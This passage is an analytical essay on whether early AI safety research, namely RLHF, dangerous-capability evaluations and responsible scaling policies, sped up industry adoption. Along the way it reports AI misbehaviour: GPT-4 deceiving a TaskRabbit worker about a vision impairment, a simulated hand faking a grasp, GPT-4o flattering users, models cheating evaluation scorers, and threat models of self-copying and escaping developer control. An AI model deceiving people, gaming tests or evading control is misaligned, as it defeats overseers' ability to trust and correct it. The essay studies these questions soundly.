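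The last option is to compare a method with similar ones that nobody developed early. If companies built those just as soon, early work probably made little difference. Methods that are similar enough are hard to find, because people may have left a method alone because it was too difficult or looked useless, and either reason would also slow a company down. With four cases and a handful of companies, such comparisons can only be suggestive.

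### An argument among effective altruists

A 2026 dispute on an online forum of the effective altruism movement shows how easily people talk past each other on this question. Members of the movement try to do as much good as they can, and have long supported AI safety work. A former journalist who now works for a funder of such work wrote that he had been wrong to dismiss AI risk in 2015, and named three people he had met at a conference that year. Chris Olah went on to more or less found mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal mechanisms, and to cofound Anthropic. Amanda Askell now shapes the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research.

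A sceptic, who admitted knowing little about the field, replied that being right about AI's importance is different from having changed anything. The sceptic argued that companies would have worked on interpretability anyway because customers don't want a black box. Governments might also have acted anyway, since Australia's plans for an AI safety institute seemed to have more to do with deepfake pornography and jobs than with human extinction.

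Defenders answered that the movement had produced more and better-staffed government institutes, outside evaluators and training programmes, often because people accepted lower pay to work there. They conceded some of this would have happened anyway, but said it was still better to have it earlier. One of them singled out Redwood's work on AI control, or keeping a model from doing damage even if it is trying to. Another reader objected that the defenders were listing activities, when the sceptic had asked whether those activities made a difference.

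The sceptic argued that companies would work on interpretability anyway because customers dislike black boxes, but gave no example of a company doing so for that reason. Such customers might also settle for a plausible explanation in words, which takes much less work than studying a model's internal computations. One defender quickly counted citations to companies' recent interpretability papers and compared the counts with an outside rating of the companies' safety practices. He called the search dumb, but expected Anthropic and Google DeepMind to come out ahead of OpenAI, and all three far ahead of everyone else, under almost any definition of interpretability. If customers' wishes were the main cause, the difference between companies should be smaller, since they all have customers. But the companies also differ in size and in how much they publish, which might also explain the difference.

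The case for control is somewhat stronger than its defender made it. Delaney and colleagues' count of company papers, which ended in July 2024, included none on control, so there was no visible sign at that time that the companies were about to do the work themselves. They might still have started in 2025 or 2026, when their own agents began to cause trouble.

Neither side gave evidence that could settle whether governments would have acted anyway. The sceptic's remark about deepfakes and jobs is most useful as a clue to what form their action would have taken. Australia might still have set up an institute, but an institute without people who worry about catastrophic risks might have tested for different things.

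The defenders have the stronger argument about interpretability's early years, because they can point to people who did the work and the sceptic has no example of anyone else who was about to do it. The sceptic may still be right that companies would have done it eventually. Neither side specified how many years they meant by "earlier".

### When the early developers work at the company

Olah's career also shows why a company's later interest in a safety method can be weak evidence that companies would have pursued it anyway. Anthropic has customers and investors and still pays for interpretability research, but Olah was already committed to interpretability when he helped found the company. As one participant in the dispute pointed out, most of Anthropic's other founders and many of its early employees also had close links to effective altruism or the neighbouring rationalist community.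 Anthropic might therefore not exist without the early safety community.

When people who valued the early research helped set a company's budget, we can't infer from the company's interest that an ordinary company would have done the work anyway, or that the research persuaded an ordinary company. The same problem arises, to a lesser degree, wherever early developers founded or staffed a company's safety team. If three companies adopt a method and former colleagues run all three safety teams, the adoptions are closer to one decision than to three.

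Early developers may have had their largest effect by joining or starting companies and taking their priorities with them. Any assessment of that effect should also count the harm it may have done. One participant in the dispute suggested that safety advocates helped start the race between AI companies by introducing DeepMind's founders to one another and supporting OpenAI's creation, though he had not looked into the history himself.

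A company with ties to the AI safety community can still provide some independent evidence. The evidence is stronger if a product team with revenue targets keeps using a method than if the safety team does. It is also evidence if the company keeps funding the method after its advocates have left, or if a rival without safety-minded founders pays to copy it.

### Is theoretical work harder to replace?

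Some people in AI safety argue that outsiders should prefer theory because companies will do the experiments. A company that stops its language model from making racist remarks keeps most of the benefit, since the fix may work only on its own model. But a theory of how an intelligent agent should reason, or of how several AI systems might fail together, could help everybody who builds AI. No single company has much reason to pay for such a theory, so it might not exist without early developers.

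The same count of company papers supports part of this, since it included many on human feedback and none on the risks of many AI systems interacting. But it also included none on control, and much of that work is experimental. Interpretability is largely experimental too, and the sceptic in the 2026 dispute could not name a company that would have started it. Whether a company can profit from the work seems to predict replaceability better than whether the work is theoretical.

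The history of discovery doesn't clearly support the claim. In the case of Diaconis's problem, decades passed before someone else discovered the theory, at least on one side of the Iron Curtain. But calculus and natural selection are also theories, and two people independently discovered each of them. Academics can also do theoretical work that others would have done, even without a commercial reason, because universities pay them to follow their curiosity.

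Theory isn't necessarily worth more, even if it is harder to replace. A company can ignore a theorem as easily as a test, and probably more easily if nobody has turned the theorem into something engineers can use. In the model of the lead, theoretical work may have a late A but also a low p.

### A checklist for the cases

1. What did the company take up, and when did regular use begin?
2. When did companies first have a commercial reason to use the method, and how much of the lead falls after the need for it arose?
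3. Who else was working on it or close to starting, and did they have ties to the early developers through staff, funding or published work?
4. What would companies probably have used instead, and would it have been worse at reducing harm?
5. What do the people involved say, and what do they gain by saying it?
6. How soon did companies adopt similar methods that nobody had developed early?
7. What are the shortest and longest delays that fit this evidence?

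## Did early work on learning from human feedback change what happened?

The leading AI companies all train their chatbots partly on people's judgments of the chatbots' answers. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed this method years before it made money. They and their critics have since argued publicly about whether the work helped, so the case is unusually well documented, although many of the people arguing have a stake in the answer.

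### From a backflip to ChatGPT

In 2017 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and colleagues there and at DeepMind showed how to train an AI system towards a goal that nobody could write down as a formula. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. The reward model, which is the second model that learns to predict such choices, gave each clip a total score. If the two clips have totals r₁ and r₂, the method assumes that a person will prefer the first with probability

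P = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

P is 50% when the totals are equal and 73% when the first is one point higher. Training adjusted the scores until these probabilities fitted people's choices as closely as possible. People kept comparing new clips as the system's behaviour changed.

The researchers tried this on simulated robots and Atari games. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true score. Atari took 5,500 comparisons, and the results varied a lot from game to game. A simulated robot also learned to do a backflip, a task with no existing score, from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. A known weakness of the method appeared right away, when a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

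OpenAI's safety researchers then moved to language. By 2020 they had used human feedback to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and people preferred its summaries to those of a model about ten times larger that had only imitated human-written ones. InstructGPT, which OpenAI announced in January 2022, extended the method to almost any written request. The training had three steps:

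1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings.
3. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make the model produce answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that step 1 had produced.

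The contractors who judged the results preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion, they preferred its answers about 85% of the time. For the largest model, the reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. The blog post *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* pointed out that even people who cared purely about capabilities should be interested, since OpenAI had got equal performance from about 100 times fewer parameters. "Performance" here means how much people liked the answers to the kinds of request that OpenAI's customers sent, and the small model contained less knowledge than the large one.

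There was therefore a commercial reason to use RLHF by early 2022 at the latest, but OpenAI did not immediately use the full method in its main product. Its model text-davinci-002, which customers used for much of 2022, was trained without reinforcement learning, by imitating written examples and the outputs that human reviewers rated highest. Text-davinci-003 added reinforcement learning in November 2022, and ChatGPT came out a few days later. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

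Other companies followed. According to *RLHF lit. review #1 and missing pieces in RLHF*, an October 2023 article in the Interconnects newsletter, RLHF was becoming central across the industry, and previously sceptical companies such as Cohere were trying hard to hire engineers who could build it.

In 2025 and 2026, RLHF is one of several training stages. Models that reason at length before answering get much of their skill in mathematics and programming from another kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program rather than a person checks the answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, largely this way, but still used a reward model of human preferences for open-ended requests. Developers have also replaced some human judges with AI ones, as Anthropic does in its Constitutional AI method. People's approval can still be a bad guide for training.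 In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### What Christiano hoped to gain

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, explained why he had worked on the method from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to make AI systems do what people want was to have people rate the systems' actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and to train the systems to take highly rated actions. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because people would struggle to judge an action's consequences, and because an AI system might behave well until it could do damage faster than anyone could respond.

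Before 2017, however, most researchers Christiano talked to weren't interested in these problems, because they thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical for more boring reasons. He wanted to remove those obstacles so that people would start on the serious problems. RLHF was a first step in the kind of work that Ord's serial depth argument favours starting early, because its stages have to be done in order.

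Christiano also thought the work had taught researchers things they could not have learned by argument. Much earlier safety research mattered only if learning from feedback required an impractical number of human judgments, and RLHF showed that it didn't. More ambitious proposals, such as debate between AI systems, use many of the same components. He argued that safety researchers who avoid all practically useful work may never learn the engineering they will need later.

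Some critics thought that RLHF would hide problems. A model trained to look good may still be bad in ways its judges miss, and companies that are happy with its behaviour may stop looking for deeper solutions. Christiano replied that researchers who want to study models without RLHF can still train them, and that without RLHF companies would patch the same problems in cruder ways. His reply is fair about research but less so about what companies use. MONA, a later training method meant to stop AI systems from learning long-term schemes that people can't follow, could probably go into commercial use almost immediately, but it reduces performance somewhat. Companies have little reason to accept that loss while RLHF and its variants work well enough.

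The more serious charge was that RLHF made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous AI closer. Christiano answered that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", and that the more important it became, the more certain it was that somebody else would have developed it. He also argued that holding back useful methods would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and make progress more abrupt once they found out. His post appeared less than two months after ChatGPT, which made his case less persuasive.

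### Would anybody else have done it?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, replied that he was very confused and that he saw RLHF as approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He also denied that others had been about to develop it. He wrote that no other company focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system in the year and a half between the two releases, leaving out Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which makes his argument stronger.

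In September 2022, DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Geoffrey Irving, one of Sparrow's senior authors, had started OpenAI's work on human feedback for language models before he moved to DeepMind. Sparrow is therefore evidence that the early researchers took the method with them, but little evidence of what DeepMind would have done without them.

Christiano said he had never thought RLHF would not happen. His team did it before it was commercially important, and he said that if they hadn't, it "would have got done later when it mattered". He thought companies would fail to adopt it only if some cruder method worked just as well.

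Christiano's best example of someone else who would have developed RLHF was John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had led the development of the algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. According to Christiano, Schulman turned to language models because GPT-3 was so successful, and would obviously have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was unconvinced because he thought Schulman was himself motivated by safety and would probably have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. He wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations with no such links to Christiano. Christiano doubted that Schulman would have stopped, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

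Christiano and Habryka were partly answering different questions. Christiano asked whether Schulman would have built RLHF if Christiano's team had not, and Schulman's skills make that quite likely. Habryka asked what would have happened if everybody who cared about safety had left the method alone, and Schulman's case is weak evidence on that question. When Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, he said he wanted to concentrate more on alignment, which gives some support to Habryka's view of his motives. In any case, Schulman worked at the same company as Christiano's team and could watch the earlier projects succeed, so his case doesn't show how soon a team without that example would have started.

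Evidence from outside OpenAI suggests the wait might have been fairly long. Cohere had commercial reasons to improve its models but was still sceptical of RLHF, and its hiring drive came after ChatGPT had shown what the method could do. RLHF was also hard to get right. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) published what they describe as the first open reproduction of OpenAI's 2020 finding that larger models produced better summaries, and listed more than 20 implementation details that mattered. They did this three and a half years after the original work, with OpenAI's paper to work from. A large company with a strong motive would have been faster, and may have reproduced the results privately.

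How long the delay would have been without the early work is a matter of judgment. A few months is plausible if Schulman would have had the idea anyway, and two or three years is plausible if companies would have been content to have their models imitate good answers until a competitor did better.

### Was imitation good enough?

Even if nobody else was close to RLHF, the early work on it could have made little difference, because companies could more easily have trained a model to imitate good answers, without reinforcement learning. Researchers at Google published a version of this in 2021 that didn't use human preferences, and several other groups were working on similar methods at about the same time as InstructGPT.

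Christiano believed that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good example conversations. He thought it succeeded more because OpenAI had designed it to talk directly to ordinary users, it was easy to access, and most people had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. As evidence, he cited comparisons of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which suggested that reinforcement learning had brought a real but modest improvement.

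Other participants in the discussion partly identified a problem with that comparison. Text-davinci-002 had already learned from outputs that human reviewers rated highly, so comparing it with its successor measures what reinforcement learning added but misses what the ratings had already contributed. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying data between the two models. InstructGPT's results fit Christiano's view moderately well. Imitation alone produced answers that people preferred to GPT-3's, and reinforcement learning improved them further.

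Habryka thought Christiano was looking at the wrong kind of improvement. In his view, earlier chatbots had failed mainly because they said offensive or controversial things, and RLHF gave developers finer control over that. Christiano replied that training on example answers gives finer control than training on ratings, though it works less well, and that earlier chatbots had failed because their underlying models were far weaker. Another participant suggested that RLHF adds little to a model's good answers but does more to prevent bad ones. If so, tests of average quality would understate RLHF's value to a company worried about bad publicity.

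In February 2023 Microsoft's Sydney chatbot, which threatened users, seemed to provide a test. Habryka relied on a guess by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, that Microsoft had trained Sydney on example conversations without RLHF. Habryka concluded that the next-best method had produced an "economically unviable" product and predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it.

Others thought Microsoft had done the training badly. One participant pointed out that Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had been through RLHF. Habryka accepted that poor data was a plausible cause, but he was sceptical and offered to bet on it. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find, which made it unusually hard to control.

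Sydney is weak evidence because it differed from ChatGPT in several ways and outsiders were guessing how Microsoft had trained it. Microsoft's first response slightly supports Christiano's view. The company limited conversations to five turns and kept the product running, which is the sort of crude fix he expected companies to find.

### Ten billion dollars and a few weeks

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. When Christiano called the figure unreasonable, Habryka explained how he would defend it:

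- Total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200–500 billion, on a broad definition that included spending inside large companies.
- This total could vary by about 50% from year to year, and about half of that variation depended on how well AI products did. Products would therefore account for $50–125 billion.
- $10 billion was between 8% and 20% of that amount, which seemed reasonable for the most successful AI product so far.

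One reader thought the total was far too high. He calculated that if four large companies each spent $50 billion, each could pay for about 55,000 people to work on AI, when their entire workforces numbered only 100,000 to 200,000. Christiano had also had a narrower definition in mind. Once he understood Habryka's, he was probably happy to agree that ChatGPT had raised investment by $10 billion, or 2–5%.

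They still disagreed about how much sooner this would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI). Christiano estimated that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT sped it up by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. Habryka assumed that the extra money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending does, and so would count for three to five times as much. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition between companies much worse. He worried less about the lost weeks than about bringing in Google and Microsoft, which he considered less careful than the existing AI companies and which might make regulation harder.

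These estimates are for ChatGPT, and RLHF can account for only part of its effect. If Habryka was right to give RLHF half the credit, his figure for it would be about four to eight weeks. Christiano's would be much smaller than the one to four weeks he estimated for ChatGPT, because he thought imitation would have worked nearly as well. In a footnote he added later, he made a wild guess that all his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, or a few days.

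Nobody had data that could settle these figures, but both men accepted that safety research could do harm through its commercial effects, and that this harm should count against its benefits. Habryka also recalled Christiano arguing, before ChatGPT, that a lack of RLHF was probably not holding back commercial AI, because otherwise people focused on capabilities would already be working on it, though Habryka said he might be misremembering. If he remembered correctly, the argument is a warning to anyone who develops a safety method early. Companies' lack of interest makes the work look worth doing, but it is easy to mistake for evidence that the method will have no commercial effect.

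### Neutral or harmful?

Another participant put the objection as a dilemma. If companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference. If they would not have, the work did harm, because he was responsible for RLHF's effect on capabilities.

Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that most research in science and engineering has only this kind of effect. If work had no effect whenever somebody else would eventually have done it, he said, then a company that builds larger language models would have no effect on AI progress. If RLHF did speed up AI, that harm would still have to be weighed against the good it did.

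He was right that the dilemma is logically flawed. It treats the early work as either entirely replaceable or not replaceable at all, when the work probably brought RLHF forward by some limited time. Its benefits and harms both depend on how long that was, but not necessarily to the same degree. Safety researchers could have used RLHF for their own experiments from 2017, while the commercial effects came mostly after 2022. If companies would have caught up quickly once they could make money from RLHF, early work could have given safety researchers several extra years with it and sped up commercial AI by only a few months.

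But this does not show that the benefits were larger. Researchers often defend work that speeds up AI by saying that it helps safety more. The forum post *a note about differential technological development* discusses this argument. A commenter there warns that most of the ways such work could help safety have not happened yet, so researchers can reach whatever conclusion they like and will be tempted to favour their own work. For RLHF, enough time has passed to ask what safety researchers did with their head start.

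### The methods that had to wait

Christiano had planned to move quickly from RLHF to methods that would help people judge work too difficult to assess alone, such as debate and decomposition, which breaks a hard question into easier ones. In 2017 he hoped to have RLHF working on language models in the first half of 2018 and a first version of decomposition by the end of that year. Both took about two and a half times as long as he expected.

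OpenAI's researchers eventually tried decomposition on whole books. A version of GPT-3 summarised short passages, then summarised those summaries, and so on until it had covered the book. This was meant to let people check each step without reading everything. The summaries were usually sensible, but they matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of the books.

In the exchange with Habryka, Christiano admitted what he called a big miscalculation. He had expected debate and decomposition to start producing interesting results with models about the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but the methods needed models roughly 100 times larger. He considered this the most compelling argument that his early work had made little difference. Most of the follow-up research did not work well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only later. Safety researchers could have left RLHF to others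 and spent those years on methods that suited smaller models.

RLHF arrived early, but the benefit Christiano most wanted from it could not begin until much larger models existed. If companies would have developed RLHF by then anyway, most of the lead was wasted. The early researchers did gain experience, and they may have made the method cleaner and easier to adapt than what companies would have built, which Christiano also counted as a benefit. These gains are much smaller than the benefit of having a working way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges.

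A method that is too early for existing models can also give its developers a reason to build bigger ones. Dario Amodei, who managed Christiano at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, later said the whole reason for scaling up language models at OpenAI was that the earlier ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. His colleague Chris Olah added that another motive was the safety team's wish to forecast AI trends so that others would take it seriously.

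Christiano thought that safety researchers had more plausibly done harm by helping to train language models than by developing RLHF. He also pointed out that the essential ideas behind these models came from outside safety research. Google researchers with no particular interest in safety invented the transformer, the design the models use, and Alec Radford at OpenAI had reasons unrelated to alignment when he first trained one to predict large amounts of text. Larger models were probably coming anyway, but according to Amodei, the people at OpenAI built them partly because their safety method needed them.

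## Did outside work on evaluations become industry practice?

Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. Its evaluations team, ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. According to METR's *Updates*, the team became a separate organisation that December and took the name METR. METR says it helped propose the frontier safety policies that most major developers now have. Evaluations are in one way better evidence than RLHF on whether developing safety methods early leads industry to adopt them, because RLHF also makes chatbots more helpful, while tests for dangerous abilities don't.

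### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

An evaluator starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI system could cause serious harm. For GPT-4, ARC Evals imagined a model that earns money, copies itself to new servers and avoids being shut down. It then chose tasks this model would need to do, such as tricking a particular person into revealing a password or setting up a language model on a new server. In one test, GPT-4 got a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a captcha for it by claiming to have a vision impairment. But overall it was ineffective at the tasks needed to copy itself.

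A failure like this is reassuring only if the evaluator has tried hard to make the model succeed. This effort, called elicitation, includes giving the model tools, better prompts, more attempts or further training on similar tasks. ARC Evals had neither the final version of GPT-4 nor the chance to train it further. *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* quotes an acknowledgement that a reliable judgment would need both.

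METR's later work on how long a task AI agents can complete shows the whole procedure. This is roughly how it applied to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025:

1. **Threat model.** An agent that can do long technical jobs alone might automate AI research or escape its developer's control.
2. **Tasks.** METR collected software tasks and estimated how long skilled people need for each, from under a minute to many hours.
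3. **Elicitation.** It gave the model a computer to work on and ran it several times on each task.
4. **Score.** It fitted a curve to the successes and failures, and read off the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.
5. **Threshold.** The developer compares the evidence with the level of ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards.

The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

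where t is the time a person needs, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives h as 4 hours 49 minutes, and 27 minutes as the length at which the model succeeded 80% of the time. Those two figures imply that k is about 0.58. The curve then predicts success on just over 70% of one-hour tasks and about 30% of 20-hour tasks. The second prediction deserves little trust, because METR had few tasks that long.

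No formula converts such a score into a decision. The threshold in Anthropic's policy at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who worked remotely for the company. A model that finishes half of all five-hour software tasks may still do that job badly, so someone at Anthropic had to judge how strongly the score suggested that the model had reached the threshold.

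The score can also depend on the evaluator's judgment. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. For example, a model might complete 60 of 100 tasks, 15 of them by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Its success rate would be 60% if cheating counts as success, 45% if it counts as failure, and 53% if the evaluator leaves those 15 tasks out.

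### From one test to company policies

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said it was committed to independent auditing. METR did not think it had carried out an audit, and later described its work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots that were done under confidentiality agreements and provided no meaningful oversight. By the time of o3 in 2025, the arrangements had improved. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI says it gave outside testers early versions of the model and the final release candidates. The testers included METR, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes.

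On 26 September 2023, six months after the GPT-4 test, ARC Evals proposed what it called responsible scaling policies. Under such a policy, a developer would state how capable its models could become before its existing protections were inadequate, describe those protections, test regularly for dangerous capabilities, promise to pause if a model reached the limit before those protections had improved, and let outsiders check that it had kept these commitments.

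Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier, but it credited ARC Evals with originating the framework and with advice on testing for autonomy. The policy kept nearly all of ARC Evals' proposal, including the pause. It mainly added a scale of AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. It kept the tests and thresholds but chose its own list of risks, including persuasion, and graded each from low to critical. OpenAI also based its decisions on the risk that remained after safeguards, so a dangerous model could still qualify for release if its safeguards worked well enough. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and called it exploratory. If the planned safeguards were not ready, DeepMind could either hold back a model or take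 other precautions.

A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish policies of this kind. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below them. Each company could choose its own thresholds and how much to involve outside testers. They had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish. METR's list of policies from that month names eight companies, five of which (Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) had no such policy when they signed. The timing suggests the promise to governments influenced these five more than METR's argument did, though the governments had taken much of the promise from policies METR had inspired.

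### What became law

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks, and those duties took effect in August 2025. In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice to show how a developer could comply, which Meta refused to sign. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must write a framework with tiers of risk, test its models against them and send the framework to the EU's AI Office. It must also use independent outside evaluators in most cases, which ARC Evals had wanted and the Seoul companies had left optional.

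California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, covers large developers of frontier models. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report to what extent outside evaluators took part in their assessments. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law lets the companies set the thresholds and does not require them to pause.

Testing and paperwork therefore made it into law more fully than the promise to stop did. A legislature can easily check whether a company has published a framework, but it would need its own technical judgment to decide when the company should halt a training run.

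### Inspect, a free shared tool

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, influenced industry in a different way, by releasing free software for building and running evaluations, called Inspect, in May 2024. A user supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect handles the rest, such as connecting to different companies' models, giving an agent an isolated computer and recording what it does. To repeat a test on a new model, a user can change one setting instead of rebuilding the test.

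The institute built Inspect for its own work and invited others to use it and contribute tests. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for scheming against their developers, announced in 2024 that it was adopting Inspect. METR had built a similar system, Vivaria, but moved to Inspect for the revised time horizons it published in January 2026. Google DeepMind has released Inspect versions of some of its dangerous-capability tests, and Anthropic built its Petri audit on Inspect.

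These statements show that evaluators regularly use Inspect and that companies use it for tools they publish, but not how many companies use it to decide on releases. Part of Inspect would probably have been easy to replace, because free software for testing language models already existed and METR was about to share its own. The gain more likely comes from having a common format, which becomes more useful as people write more tests for it.

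A company can adopt Inspect without accepting anyone's view of how dangerous AI is, and trying it costs almost nothing. But using it does not commit the company to running hard tests or acting on the results.

### What would companies have done without METR?

Companies were already testing for dangerous behaviour. In August 2022, OpenAI began bringing in more than 50 outside experts to look for faults in GPT-4, a practice known as red-teaming. ARC Evals was one of many participants. Anthropic reported in July 2023 that it had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts who tried to get harmful information out of its models. That same month, seven companies promised the White House that their models would undergo internal and external testing before release. Some form of testing for weapons and hacking capabilities would almost certainly have spread in 2023 or 2024 without METR.

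Company staff also helped to develop the idea of dangerous-capability evaluations. Toby Shevlane of DeepMind was the lead author of *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a May 2023 proposal that described such tests and how a developer could act on them. His co-authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere and included Christiano, so the paper isn't evidence of what DeepMind would have done alone. Most of these people had worked together or read one another's drafts. The ties at Anthropic were particularly close. Holden Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, worked with ARC Evals on its proposal in 2023. Anthropic, the first company to adopt the policy, was therefore also among the companies least independent of the people who proposed it.

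The commitment to act on the results was harder to replace. Red-teamers normally report what they find, and the company then decides what to do. ARC Evals, later renamed METR, asked companies to decide publicly in advance, before they could know what the promise would require them to give up. In 2023, customers were not asking for this and no law required it. Without METR, the commitments could plausibly have come a few months later if DeepMind's staff had pushed the idea, or been delayed until the European code of July 2025 if they had not.

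Even the longer delay may have done little harm. A company needs its policy once a model reaches one of the policy's important thresholds. Anthropic first turned on its stricter safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. METR's work therefore brought no useful lead if companies would otherwise have written their policies for the Paris summit, a lead of between two and three months if they would have waited for the European duties in August 2025, and about seven months if they would have waited for the Californian law. These estimates assume that governments would have asked for the same thing on the same dates without an example to copy, which is doubtful.

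METR probably had more effect on what evaluations tested. OpenAI's other red-teamers concentrated on familiar subjects such as chemistry, hacking and disinformation, while METR, then called ARC Evals, tested whether a model could get out of its developer's control. In their promise to the White House four months after the GPT-4 test, the companies mentioned models that copy themselves. That may reflect METR's influence or a worry that several people shared, but self-copying is not an obvious thing for a company selling chatbots to test.

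Companies have also adopted specific outside tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that the Virology Capabilities Test, built by the nonprofit SecureBio, is among the three most common public benchmarks in companies' biological assessments. It is so hard that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. On their own, companies might have used an easier test that their models failed, which would have made the models appear safe, or one that any recent model would pass.

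Without donor-funded groups like METR, evaluations would probably have lost independence more than anything else. Companies would still have hired testers, but more of those testers would have depended on the companies for their next contract.

### Did the policies change what companies did?

Claude Opus 4 is the clearest case of a policy having its intended effect. Anthropic had said in advance that it would add safeguards if it could not rule out a certain danger, and it did so. These included filters against weapons-related requests and tighter protection against theft of the model. Anthropic still released the model on schedule, which is how the policy was meant to work when a company is ready.

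The policies were much less successful as promises to stop. In October 2024, Anthropic said it would delay releasing a model that came close to certain dangerous capabilities until it could contain the risk, according to Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, warned in the same article that without hard constraints a company can easily convince itself to cut testing short to keep up with rivals. OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025 to let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

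Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the third version of its policy dropped the pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relied more on regular risk reports and published plans for improving safety.

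Anthropic, which had the closest ties to the idea's originators, kept the evaluations but gave up the commitment. A reasonable argument for the change is that the world may be no safer if one careful company stops while several careless ones continue. But the early developers had designed the promise to hold when it became hard to keep, and competition was the most predictable difficulty. A commitment that depends on having a comfortable lead adds little in the situation ARC Evals had in mind.

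The risk reports at least give outsiders something to check. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about AI systems that speed up AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its model. METR criticized the survey's sample size and wording, said that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get, and thought the overall argument missed ways in which research might accelerate. Anthropic let METR publish this criticism, which suggests that it wanted more than an endorsement. It is harder to tell whether the review changed any decision about a model.

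### Are the tests good enough?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether tests presented as measures of safety measured anything apart from general ability. The researchers used standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills to give each of several dozen models a single capability score, then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark followed it. Many followed it closely, including those on a well-known test of truthfulness. A company could therefore make a model bigger and present the resulting rise in its safety score as progress on safety. On some other benchmarks, scores got worse as capability rose, for instance because more capable models knew more that would help someone build a weapon.

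The criticism applies when a company uses a benchmark score as proof that a model will behave well. It does not apply in the same way to dangerous-capability evaluations, because scores on those are supposed to rise with capability. Researchers have since put more effort into observing models' behaviour directly, with audits like Petri, and into checking whether companies' evidence supports their claims.

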